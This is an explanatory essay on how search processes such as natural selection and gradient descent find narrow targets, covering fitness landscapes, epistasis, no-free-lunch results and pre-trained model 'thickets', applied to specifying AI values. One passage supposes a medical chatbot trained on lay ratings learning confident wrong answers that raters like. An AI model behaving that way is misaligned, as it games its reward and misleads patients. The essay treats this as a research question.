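# When search processes find narrow targets, and what that means for specifying values

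## Search, landscapes and targets: the terms of the question

A search process is a procedure that repeatedly varies a candidate and keeps what scores better. Natural selection is the oldest example, with organisms as the candidates and reproduction as the score. Gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks, is a newer one. Both explore spaces of possible designs too large to check one by one, and both have found designs that make up a tiny share of those spaces, such as working eyes and programs that translate between languages. The target region is the set of designs that count as success. Evolutionary biologists have long asked how often a search ends inside a small target region and why it sometimes ends elsewhere. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers rely on training to give AI systems their values, and many authors think that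 the acceptable values are a very small target.

### Natural selection

An organism's genotype is its hereditary information, the sequence of its DNA. Its phenotype is its actual traits, including its build, chemistry and behaviour. Mutations are changes in the DNA, many of them copying errors, and some alter the phenotype. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the conditions for selection as the biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and fitness (roughly, success in leaving offspring) passes from parent to offspring. Darwin illustrated selection with a population of wolves. Those with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more long-legged cubs, until long legs are common. Differences that are not inherited do not accumulate over generations. The Open University's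 *Evolution through natural selection* gives the example of a toad that grows large because it lives in a garden full of food, and does not pass its size on to its offspring.

### Wright's landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright addressed the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. The organiser, E. M. East, wanted pictures because he feared that biologists would not follow Wright's mathematics, according to Pigliucci (2008) in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*. Wright presented what biologists now call a fitness landscape, which maps every possible genotype to its fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours.

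Wright began with small cases. Five genes that each come in two versions give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each one change away from five others and two changes away from ten. Real organisms have far more genes, and Wright put the number of possible combinations at around 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) quotes this figure in its history of the idea. No population can contain more than a tiny fraction of these combinations. Wright then let height stand for fitness and drew the result as a contour map, with peaks where genes work well together and valleys where they do not.

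On the map, a population on a slope moves uphill because fitter neighbours leave more offspring. It stops when it reaches a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its immediate neighbours, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere. The route to the higher peak runs through less fit genotypes, which selection removes as they appear. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) reprints Wright's statement that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". For Wright, the central problem of evolution was how a species gets from that peak to a higher one.

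Wright's answer was that species split into small, partly isolated groups. In a small group, chance alone can shift the frequencies of genes (genetic drift), so a few groups cross a valley to the foot of a higher peak. They climb it, and their migrants then spread the better combination of genes. Biologists have never settled how often this happens. Pigliucci also doubts that the problem is as important as Wright thought. Perhaps selection does little more than eliminate what cannot survive, in which case a species can persist on a modest peak for as long as the peak lasts.

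### Training a neural network

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. An input, such as an image or a passage of text turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. Before training, the parameters are random, so the output is noise.

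To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a single number that is larger the worse the outputs are. They then calculate, for every parameter at once, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent. A training run repeats this step many times.

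The language models behind chatbots go through two broad stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue almost any kind of text, including rude, false and dangerous text.

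Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Some of this is further imitation, in which the model learns from examples of good conversations. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the parameters makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward can come from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Developers also do much of their deliberate work on a model's conduct at this stage.

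### The two searches side by side

Selection climbs fitness and gradient descent descends loss, but the difference is only a sign convention. As Frank (2025) notes in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, negating the loss turns descent into ascent. Reinforcement learning already uses the biologist's sign, since it climbs reward. In 1895 the French engineer Armand Janet used the downhill convention for evolution, drawing a surface on which selection pulled species down into valleys, much as gravity would. Dietrich and Skipper found almost no evidence that anyone took it up.

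The resemblance is more than pictorial. In the 1970s Russell Lande derived an equation for how the average traits of a population change from one generation to the next:

Δz = G ∇ ln W

In this equation z is the list of average trait values, W is the population's mean fitness, and G is the matrix of how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that the equation is literally gradient ascent. G acts like the step size η in training, except that if a population has no heritable variation in some direction, selection cannot move it that way, however steep the slope. Frank writes natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and most other learning methods as cases of one law, in which each change is the sum of a rescaled slope, a bias and some noise.

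Frank presents the law as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it holds for any landscape. It therefore justifies asking the same questions about both searches, but not assuming that an answer found for one holds for the other.

Natural selection and gradient descent also search differently. Selection acts on a population spread over many genotypes, while gradient descent usually moves a single set of parameters. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, while the gradient gives the locally best direction. This second difference is smaller than it looks, because Grimmer describes a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues in which small random mutations to a network, with a rule that favours improvements, approximate gradient descent with added noise. A firmer difference is that engineers choose the loss and can replace it if they dislike the results,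 whereas nobody chose fitness.

### Thousands to trillions of dimensions

Wright's contour map has only two horizontal dimensions, which makes it misleading in a way that matters for both searches. An accurate map of the 32 combinations above would need five, plus one for fitness, and by Wright's own conservative figures, a map for a real species would need about 9,000. A map for a neural network would need one for each parameter, and the largest language models have a trillion or more.

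Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, argued in a letter to Wright in 1931, the year before the paper appeared, that stable peaks become rarer as dimensions are added, because most flat points on a high-dimensional surface are saddles, from which some directions lead up and others down. Suppose, as a simplification, that each direction at a flat point is equally likely to curve upwards or downwards, independently of the others. The point is a peak only if every direction curves downwards, which happens one time in four in two dimensions, about one time in a million in twenty dimensions, and less than one time in 10²⁷⁰⁰ in 9,000 dimensions. A population that looks trapped on a two-dimensional map may therefore have an uphill route in a third dimension. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, call such routes "extra-dimensional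 bypasses".

Wright was not persuaded, and Fisher's argument does have gaps. The directions in a real landscape are not independent coin tosses. And even if only a tiny proportion of flat points are peaks, there can still be many peaks, because the number of flat points is astronomical. Pigliucci is still right to warn that intuitions from low-dimensional landscapes are not a reliable guide to real ones. Neither the picture of a climber stranded on a foothill nor Fisher's reply is evidence about whether searches get stuck, so that has to be measured.

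### Score, target and stability

To ask whether a search "worked" is to ask up to three things at once:

- Does the search reach a high score?
- Does the high score lie in the target region?
- Does the result stay in the target region under new conditions?

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives true answers to medical questions, and trains it on ratings from people with no medical education. The score question is whether training finds answers that the raters like. Wright's worry about local peaks applies to this question. The target question is whether the answers that raters like are true. Raters may like a confident mistake as much as a correct answer, or more, and then a better search makes things worse because it is better at finding such mistakes. The stability question is whether a model that answers truthfully in training still does so when a patient describes a new disease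 or argues back, or after the company retrains it for another purpose.

In biology the score is fitness, and a target exists only because somebody names one. A hospital may care whether bacteria become resistant to a drug, and a breeder may care whether dogs become tame. If the named target is high fitness, asking whether evolution reaches the target is the same as asking whether it reaches a high score. This may be why discussions of evolution often treat the two questions as one.

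Biological landscapes can also change with conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* describes an experiment in which Andreas Wagner's group in Zurich built more than 260,000 variants of the bacterium *E. coli* and recorded how well each grew when exposed to an antibiotic. A different dose or a higher temperature would have given a different landscape, so a genotype at a peak in one set of conditions could be partway down a slope in another.

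What happens next depends on whether the search is still running. A species remains under selection, so it moves with the landscape if it has enough variation. A network whose training has ended applies its old parameters to the new inputs. Continued search does not guarantee stability, because the selection that can hold a population in the target region also carries it out once the score favours something else.

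The three questions can have quite different answers. If lasting success requires a yes to each, its probability is a product:

P(success) = P(high score) × P(in target, given high score) × P(stays, given both)

Three factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and a single factor near zero brings the product close to zero however good the others are. A high score is not always necessary, though, since bacteria halfway up a slope may already be resistant enough to survive the treatment.

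### The question for values

Here, an AI system's values are what it tends to pursue and what it refuses to do across the situations it meets. Every trained model ends up with values, whether or not the developer considers them, because the text, example conversations and rewards used in training all shape what the model does. Value specification is the task of setting those values deliberately, through rules, data, reward or training. The target region is the set of human-compatible values, meaning those that would lead a powerful AI system to act in ways humans could accept, even if they don't match human values exactly.

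Many authors call this a narrow target and infer that training will probably miss it. That inference depends on the answers to all three questions. Good marks on tests of conduct answer the score question, but a system with quite different values might earn the same marks. Values that are harmless in a chatbot may also become harmful in a system with much more power, or after another round of training.

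Natural selection and the training of language models have both hit some narrow targets and missed others. Selection produced image-forming eyes in vertebrates and, separately, in octopuses, but it also left the giraffe with a nerve that runs from the brain to the larynx by way of the chest. Training on next-token prediction has produced models that write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, although such sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words. Some of the sentences these models write are fluent but false. Evidently, neither the narrowness of the target nor the power of the search alone determines whether a search succeeds. The question for value specification is which conditions separated the hits from the misses, and which of those conditions hold when the target is a set of values.

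## How small a target is and why size alone does not decide the outcome

We can measure how narrow a target is by the fraction p of the whole space that counts as success. Picking candidates at random, without learning from failures, takes 1/p tries on average. Since p is often extremely small, a convenient measure of difficulty is log₂(1/p) bits. Each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, so a 10-bit target takes about a thousand and a 20-bit target about a million.

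Reliability is the probability that a given search, from a given start, ends in the target. Srivastava and colleagues define a genotype's reachability this way for adaptive walks (sequences of single changes, each of which raises fitness) that begin from specified conditions. For blind search, p determines reliability. Every other search starts from a particular place and uses what it learns along the way, so one search may almost always find a target that another almost always misses.

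### The same phrase with more and less feedback

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet* as a target. It has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so it is one of 27²⁸ possible strings. That is about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, or 133 bits. A computer that tried a billion random strings a second would take about 4 × 10²³ years on average to find it.

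Now suppose that after each attempt somebody marks the correct characters, and the guesser keeps those and guesses the others again. Each character has a 1 in 27 chance of being guessed correctly in any round, so it takes 27 rounds on average. The whole phrase takes about 105 rounds on average, because all 28 characters must be correct. Dawkins's own program instead copied a string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase and repeated the process, finishing within a few dozen generations. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one respect, since evolution has no distant goal to compare organisms with.

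If the guesser learns only whether the whole string is right, each miss rules out only one of about 10⁴⁰ strings, so the search again takes about that many tries, even though the target is still 133 bits.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, worked out the general case, in reply to the claim that evolution has not had enough time. For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, with a mark on every letter, the average number of rounds is very nearly

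(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + ½

Guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters takes roughly K log L rounds if correct letters are kept after each round, and K^L if the whole word must be right at once. "There's Plenty of Time for Evolution" gives a biological example with 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance per year of producing a favourable mutation. It would take more than 10³²⁰⁰⁰ years for all of them to improve in the same year, but only about 400 years if each gene keeps its improvement while the others catch up.

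The 400 years is not a realistic estimate. As Wilf and Ewens acknowledge, chance eliminates many favourable mutations before they spread, and those that do spread need many generations. A deeper objection is that the model gives feedback on each letter separately, so a correct letter is marked correct whatever the other letters are. In organisms, the effect of a mutation often depends on which other mutations are present. Biologists call this epistasis, and Srivastava and colleagues describe it as ubiquitous.

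The phrase gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that the marks apply only to whole blocks of characters, so that a block with one mistake looks no better than a block of gibberish, and the guesser has to guess all of it again. The same reasoning then gives these averages:

| Characters per block | Rounds to complete the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
| 2 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 1.4 million |
| 7 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
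| 14 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The bottom row is a needle-in-a-haystack landscape, which is flat everywhere except at the target. No search process does better than blind guessing there, because all scores are the same until the search hits the target. Even pairs take more than twenty times as many rounds as single characters.

Real landscapes lie somewhere between the top and bottom rows, and biologists' measurements show that many are closer to the top. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, cites a dozen studies in which a sum of separate contributions, or a curved function of such sums, describes the data well. A curve that always rises with the sum changes how much a mutation helps but not whether it helps. Interactions that reverse a mutation's effect matter more because they can create local peaks.

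Kinney also counted the sequences near the top of additive landscapes and found that their number grows very fast with distance below the maximum. The best sequence may therefore be a far smaller target than the set of good ones. The same is true of the phrase, which a reader would still recognise with two wrong characters. Accepting all 256,257 strings with at most two wrong characters lowers the difficulty by 18 bits, to 115.

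### Polynomial and exponential time

A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how the time evolution needs to discover a new function grows with the length L of the sequence. Computer scientists distinguish between polynomial growth, such as L², and exponential growth, such as 2^L. If L doubles, L² becomes four times as large, but 2^L is squared, so exponential growth puts the target out of reach for long sequences.

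In their basic model, the target consists of a central sequence and every sequence that differs from it in no more than a certain share of positions. Fitness is the same everywhere else, so the population drifts at random until it reaches the target. They proved that the average time this takes is polynomial if that share is three-quarters or more, and exponential if it is less.

The threshold comes from DNA's four-letter alphabet, because a random sequence differs from the centre at about three-quarters of its positions. A population closer than this tends to drift away, since every mutation at a correct letter makes it wrong, while only one in three mutations at a wrong letter corrects it. If a 1,000-letter sequence can have up to half its letters wrong and still work, the target contains about 10⁵³⁸ sequences, but these are only about one in 10⁶⁴ of all sequences of that length. Bacteria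 have had at most about 10¹⁴ generations since life began. Even if 10³⁰ cells, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth, had each tried a new sequence in every generation, they would have tried only 10⁴⁴ sequences.

Several obvious remedies fail. Running many independent searches at once does not help if they start far from the target, unless the number of searches is exponential. Scattering many targets at random through the space does not necessarily help either. Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, speeds up such a search by at most a factor proportional to L, so the search still takes exponential time. Even when searches start only a few mutations from the target, the *average* time is exponential, because most of them drift away and can then wander through the whole space.

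Restarting repeatedly from near the target does work. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the spare copy can mutate while the original keeps working, and this can happen many times. Suppose each spare copy starts two letters away from the only sequence that works. Its first mutation has a 2 in 3,000 chance of correcting one of the wrong letters, since it must hit one of two positions out of 1,000 and supply the right one of three alternative letters. The second mutation then has a 1 in 3,000 chance of correcting the other. About one copy in 4.5 million goes straight to the target, and it does not matter that nearly all the others are lost. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and prove that the number of restarts it needs is polynomial in L, even without selection.

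These theorems imply poor prospects for searches that start far from the target and get no guidance, but they don't establish how often evolution is in that position. The model can include some guidance by treating the whole slope of a high enough mountain as part of the target. If the slope extends across the entire space, as it does when every letter of the phrase gets a mark, the enlarged target is wide enough for the search to finish in polynomial time. Some functions may also be much more common than the model assumes. David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated a new RNA enzyme from a pool of random sequences, though Chatterjee and colleagues, who mention this result, doubt that it could be a general solution for long sequences.

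### No free lunch

Feedback helps a search only if it carries information about where the target is. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers the case where it carries none. They proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible landscape with equal weight.

Suppose there are four designs, each of which scores 0 or 1, so that there are 16 possible landscapes. If a search tries the first design and finds a 1, eight landscapes fit that result. Each of the other three designs scores 1 in exactly four of those eight, so the result gives no reason to try one of those designs before another. The same holds for the untried designs at every later step. Averaged over all 16 landscapes, a hill-climbing method therefore does no better than random guessing, or than a method that moves away from every good design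 it finds, provided that none of them tries the same design twice.

In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) turned this statement about averages into a limit on how many problems a given search can do well on. Each problem consists of a target and a source of information the search can consult, such as a fitness function or a set of training examples. Montañez proved that when targets occupy a fraction p of the search space, a given search has a success probability of at least q per try on at most a fraction p/q of all such problems. For targets as small as Dawkins's phrase and q = ½, this is fewer than one problem in 10³⁹.

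*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) defines a search's bias towards a target as its average probability of success minus p, the probability of success by random guessing. A search's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. The share of these targets towards which it has a bias of q or more is at most p/(p + q), so any one search can do much better than random guessing on only a small share of them.

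The proofs rest on the fact that the probabilities of where a try lands add up to one across the whole space. On any one try, a search can therefore give at most ten designs a probability of one tenth or more, whether the space contains a hundred designs or 10⁴⁰. No search can be good at finding every tiny target, so one that reliably finds a particular tiny target must have an advantage that suits that target.

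These counts don't show that a particular search must fail on a particular problem. They give equal weight to every pairing of target and information, including those in which the fitness function is irrelevant to the target or leads away from it. If someone randomly shuffled the altitudes on a map of Switzerland, the result would count as much as the real landscape. Nearly all possible landscapes look like the shuffled version, though hikers never encounter such terrain. Montañez and colleagues report a similar objection from James McDermott, that the theorem needs a set of problems that includes every such reshuffling, while engineers fit their methods to the problems they actually have.

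Montañez's reply is that the newer results do not need the reshufflings, and that favourable problems are few whatever the real world's distribution over problems may be. That is correct, but problems that are few among the possible ones can still be common among the actual ones. Montañez accepts as much, and gives a more hopeful bound for cases where the information does depend on the target. If all targets of a given size are equally likely beforehand, then

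q ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(1/p)

where I is the number of bits that the information source carries about the target. Take the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of sorting 100 items into two classes, and count as success any that agrees with the truth on at least 90 items. This target costs about 56 bits. With training data that carries 28 bits about it, no method can succeed on its first try more than about 52% of the time. With 56 bits or more, the bound no longer rules anything out, although a search may still fail to use the information it has.

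### The distance from the start

Someone who starts with Dawkins's phrase with two characters wrong needs only 18 bits to pick out the right string, rather than 133, because only 256,257 strings lie within two changes of that start. A target's size depends on how candidates are drawn, and the sensible way to draw them depends on where the search begins.

A neural network's starting point is its architecture and its random initial parameters. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, asked whether an untrained network must already overlap slightly with a target for gradient descent to learn it. They measured this initial alignment by averaging each neuron's squared correlation with the target function over random initialisations and taking the largest value. They proved that if the alignment shrinks faster than any power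 of 1/n as the number of inputs n grows, noisy gradient descent cannot do noticeably better than chance in a polynomial number of steps. The proof covers fully connected networks and functions with two-valued inputs and outputs, and strictly speaking it applies to a version of the task with extra, irrelevant inputs.

In the parity problem, the task is to say whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones. With 100 inputs, the subset is a 100-bit target, and little more than 100 examples contain enough information to identify it. The elimination method that schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations can find the subset from those examples, but gradient descent cannot. A guess at the subset that is wrong about one input gives the right answer half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about all of them, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

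Pre-training moves the start. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how densely good solutions lie around the parameters of pre-trained language models. They added random noise to all the parameters and tested the noisy copies on various tasks. The solution density is the probability that a copy beats the original's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score, θ the trained parameters and ε the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each parameter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for a model with half a billion parameters to 64% for one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a game of reaching a given number by arithmetic, it rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola describe solutions as a needle in a haystack for small models and a thicket for large ones. Without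 pre-training, random guessing achieved almost nothing at any model size.

Matching the original is a low bar, however, and a theorem by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, helps to show how low. Wherever the score changes in a nearly straight line, a random step has an even chance of going uphill, however many parameters there are. The best of N random steps gains about

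σ‖a‖ √(2 ln N)

where σ is the noise level and ‖a‖ the steepness of the slope. The number of parameters does not appear. A random direction in a billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to the slope, but a random step is also very long, because every parameter adds to its length, and the two effects cancel. A density of around 60% is therefore not far from what any smooth slope would produce, once ties count as successes. It is more telling that the share of copies with clear gains, of five points for example, also grows with model size. The theorem may not cover those gains, since Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found the straight-line regime at a noise level of about 0.0001 in a half-billion-parameter model, a fiftieth of the level that Gan and Isola used.

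Gan and Isola also turned guessing into a training method. They made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on 200 examples, and combined their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement-learning models usually answered without a vote. Part of the gain was superficial. For a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19 percentage points came from putting answers in the required format and 12 from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

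Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing the parameters. They instead gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then applied the same selection and voting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to the parameters. The success of guessing and voting is therefore weak evidence for a thicket of experts. This criticism does not apply to the density figures, which concern single copies and involve no vote, but those figures do not show that the better copies reason differently.

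Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested how easily they could redirect a model at different stages of its pre-training. They tried to make it write in each of 42 non-Latin scripts by training a single vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal activity in the same way for every input. This worked for 7 or 8 of the scripts after 9 billion tokens of pre-training, and for 38 to 41 after 105 billion. The scripts had not changed, but further pre-training had put most of them within reach of this simple method. A more flexible method of fine-tuning worked for at least 40 scripts at the earlier stage, so whether a search reaches its target depends on the search method as well as the starting point.

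They also measured how far they could turn such a vector before it stopped working, for nine behaviours that included personas, output formats and a letter cipher. On average, half the effect survived a turn of 50 degrees, but in a space of 2,000 dimensions fewer than one random direction in 10²⁰⁰ lies that close to a given one. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search on these behaviours, it found improved copies in 17% of cases where the working region was widest, and in none of 18 models for the three behaviours where it was narrowest. Gradient descent, starting from the same models, had already found the vector at the centre of each region.

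## Rugged landscapes and when climbing stops at a local peak

A search that starts within reach of a target can still stop at a local peak on the way. Wright thought this would happen often, and Fisher doubted it. Neither had much data, and decades passed before anyone measured the fitness of every genotype in even a small landscape. Biologists have now done this for a number of genes, and how often searches stop at local peaks depends on the gene and on what counts as reaching the target.

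### How mutations get in each other's way

In sign epistasis, a mutation helps some genotypes and harms others. Suppose two genes each come in two versions, and the four genotypes have these fitnesses: ab 1.0, Ab 0.9, aB 0.9 and AB 1.2. Changing a to A lowers fitness by 0.1 if the other gene is b, but raises it by 0.3 if the other gene is B. The effect of changing b to B depends on the first gene in the same way. When two mutations each reverse the other's effect, the epistasis is reciprocal. A population at ab is on a local peak because both single changes are harmful, even though AB, two changes away, is fitter. If Ab had a fitness of 1.1 instead, only B would be harmful on its own, and the population could acquire A and then B.

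A landscape without neutral mutations can have several peaks only if reciprocal sign epistasis occurs somewhere in it, and n peaks require at least n − 1 instances, according to results that Srivastava and colleagues review. The converse does not hold. Add a third gene to the example, with versions c and C:

| | with c | with C |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Ab | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| aB | 0.90 | 1.07 |
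| AB | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The left-hand column is the old landscape, including its valley. A population at abc can now get around the valley by gaining C and later losing it, climbing through abC, AbC and ABC to ABc, the only peak. This is a small example of an extra-dimensional bypass, which *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* documents for four positions in a bacterial protein. Even a large landscape in which nearly every pair of genes shows reciprocal sign epistasis can have a single peak, so you can't tell how many peaks a landscape has by counting such pairs.

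### Four model landscapes

Theorists compare real landscapes with a few standard models. One is the additive model, in which each gene contributes a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes. This landscape has one peak, and a genotype d changes away can reach it by making those changes in any of d! orders.

The House-of-Cards model is the opposite extreme. Every genotype gets a random fitness, independent of its neighbours' fitness, so a single mutation can undo all the gains from earlier selection.

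The NK model covers the range between additive and House of Cards landscapes. Each gene makes a random contribution to fitness, determined by its own version and the versions of K other genes. The landscape is additive when K is zero and a House of Cards when each gene's contribution depends on all the other genes.

The Rough Mount Fuji model takes a steady slope towards one genotype and adds a random number at every point:

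fitness = −c × d + η

Here d is the distance from the favoured genotype, c is the steepness of the slope and η is the random part.

The House-of-Cards model is simple enough for an exact count of its peaks. With a possible letters at each of L positions, every genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours. It is a peak if it is the fittest in a group of (a − 1)L + 1 genotypes, namely itself and its neighbours. All members of the group are equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is

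1 / ((a − 1)L + 1)

For nine DNA sites, a is 4 and L is 9, so each genotype has 27 neighbours and a 1/28 probability of being a peak. About 9,360 of the 4⁹ = 262,144 genotypes are peaks.

This is far more than the coin-toss version of Fisher's argument would suggest, since 27 coins all come up heads only once in 134 million throws. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same genotype, and an exceptionally fit genotype comes out ahead in every one. In a gene of 1,000 letters, only one genotype in 3,001 would be a peak, but that would still make about 4 × 10⁵⁹⁸ peaks. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) shows that the number of peaks in such landscapes grows almost as fast as the number of genotypes.

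### More peaks do not always mean fewer paths

One would expect a landscape with more peaks to be harder to cross. In the models this is often false.

Take the House of Cards first, and let a genotype's fitness be its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose that two genotypes differ in fitness by β. A path of ℓ steps between them goes uphill all the way only if the ℓ − 1 genotypes along it all fall inside that gap and come in ascending order, which has probability

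β^(ℓ−1) / (ℓ − 1)!

There are ℓ! direct paths, on which every step brings the population closer to its destination, so the expected number of open ones is ℓβ^(ℓ−1). With ℓ = 100 steps and a gap of β = 0.9, this is 0.003, so an open direct path almost never exists.

Each detour is even less likely to be open, but there are vastly more of them. Krug and Oros give formulas for the resulting threshold, which is a gap of about 0.47 for two long DNA sequences that differ at three-quarters of their positions, as random sequences do on average. An uphill path almost never exists below that gap and almost always exists above it, though part of the second claim is still a conjecture. Since nearly all peaks in such a landscape have ranks very close to 1, a typical peak can be reached from almost every genotype in the bottom 53%. The adaptive basin of a peak is the set of all genotypes with an uphill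 path to it, and Srivastava and colleagues cite an average basin size of 52.8% of all genotypes. Basins this large have to overlap. A genotype in the bottom half belongs to the basins of most peaks, though any one walk from it ends at only one.

An NK landscape with 200 genes in 100 separate pairs, where each gene interacts only with its partner, is far less rugged than a House of Cards of the same size. It has one peak for every 5 × 10⁴⁷ genotypes, compared with one for every 201. If a population starts with the wrong version of every gene, each pair has an uphill path to its best combination unless the starting combination is fitter than both of those in between, which happens one time in three. The population can reach the highest peak only if all 100 pairs have an uphill path, and the probability of that is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Changes to other genes can't open a path for a pair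 that lacks one, because they don't affect that pair. Krug and Oros report the same outcome for most of the common ways of arranging a few interactions per gene.

In a Rough Mount Fuji landscape, however gentle the overall slope, the chance that at least one direct path climbs at every step from the far end of the slope to the favoured genotype approaches certainty as the sequence gets longer. The number of possible orders of mutations grows so fast that a small upward bias in each step is enough.

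Some landscapes have many peaks and many paths to them. Suppose that every set of mutations helps less, or harms more, as other mutations accumulate. Experiments with evolving microbes often show diminishing returns of this sort. Krug and Oros prove that in such a landscape a population that starts with none of the mutations can reach every peak by acquiring that peak's mutations in any order. With ten genes, as many as 252 of the 1,024 genotypes can be peaks, all reachable from that starting point.

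### Long climbs, valleys and population size

Even when a landscape has only one peak, reaching it may take too many steps. In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. On these landscapes, the number of steps needed by a walk that always takes the best available step grows faster than any power of the number of genes. In one of his examples, quoted by Srivastava and colleagues, a population with 120 genes that took one step every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature, and the models greatly simplify evolution.

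Real populations can also cross a valley, which an adaptive walk cannot do. In the two-gene example, a few carriers of the harmful genotype Ab may survive for some generations in a large population. If one of their descendants acquires B before the line dies out, it has a fitness of 1.2 and its offspring can take over. The population then moves from ab to AB without Ab ever becoming common, which biologists call stochastic tunnelling.

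Jumps of two mutations could carry a population a long way in some landscapes. In *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes*, Østman, Hintze and Adami (2010) located every peak in NK landscapes with 20 genes. High peaks tended to be near other high peaks. In the more rugged landscapes, two-mutation jumps linked the peaks into networks that spanned almost the whole space, as long as the networks included some lower peaks.

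Wright hoped that small populations would do the exploring. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacterial populations that began with 100, 10,000 or a million cells, on 50 rugged landscapes. The largest climbed fastest because the best available mutation nearly always arose and spread through the population, but for the same reason they kept ending on the same few peaks. The medium-sized populations took more varied routes and finished higher than the large ones in 22% of comparisons (2% to 54%, depending on the landscape). Most of the smallest were still climbing when the simulation ended. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) reports that the advantage smaller populations have on particular landscapes disappears when fitness is averaged over many House-of-Cards landscapes,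 where mean fitness increased with population size at all times.

### Five mutations in a resistance enzyme

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, measured a landscape as small as the one Wright began with. Bacteria use the enzyme beta-lactamase to break down penicillin and related drugs. Five mutations in the enzyme's gene together increase resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of the five mutations and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop bacteria carrying each combination from growing.

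The five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. In 102 of them, at least one step fails to increase resistance. Assuming selection never spreads such a mutation, only the other 18 orders are open. These are far from equally likely, and half of all populations would follow the same two to four of them.

The chemistry explains some of this. A mutation called G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable. Another, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. M182T brings no benefit on its own, but it makes a bacterium that already has G238S about 23 times as resistant.

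The paper's title makes evolution sound badly constrained, and sign epistasis does restrict the order in which the mutations can occur here. But every combination except the best has at least one single mutation that improves it, so the landscape has only one peak, and no population can get stuck below it. This is partly because Weinreich and colleagues chose five mutations that they already knew worked well together.

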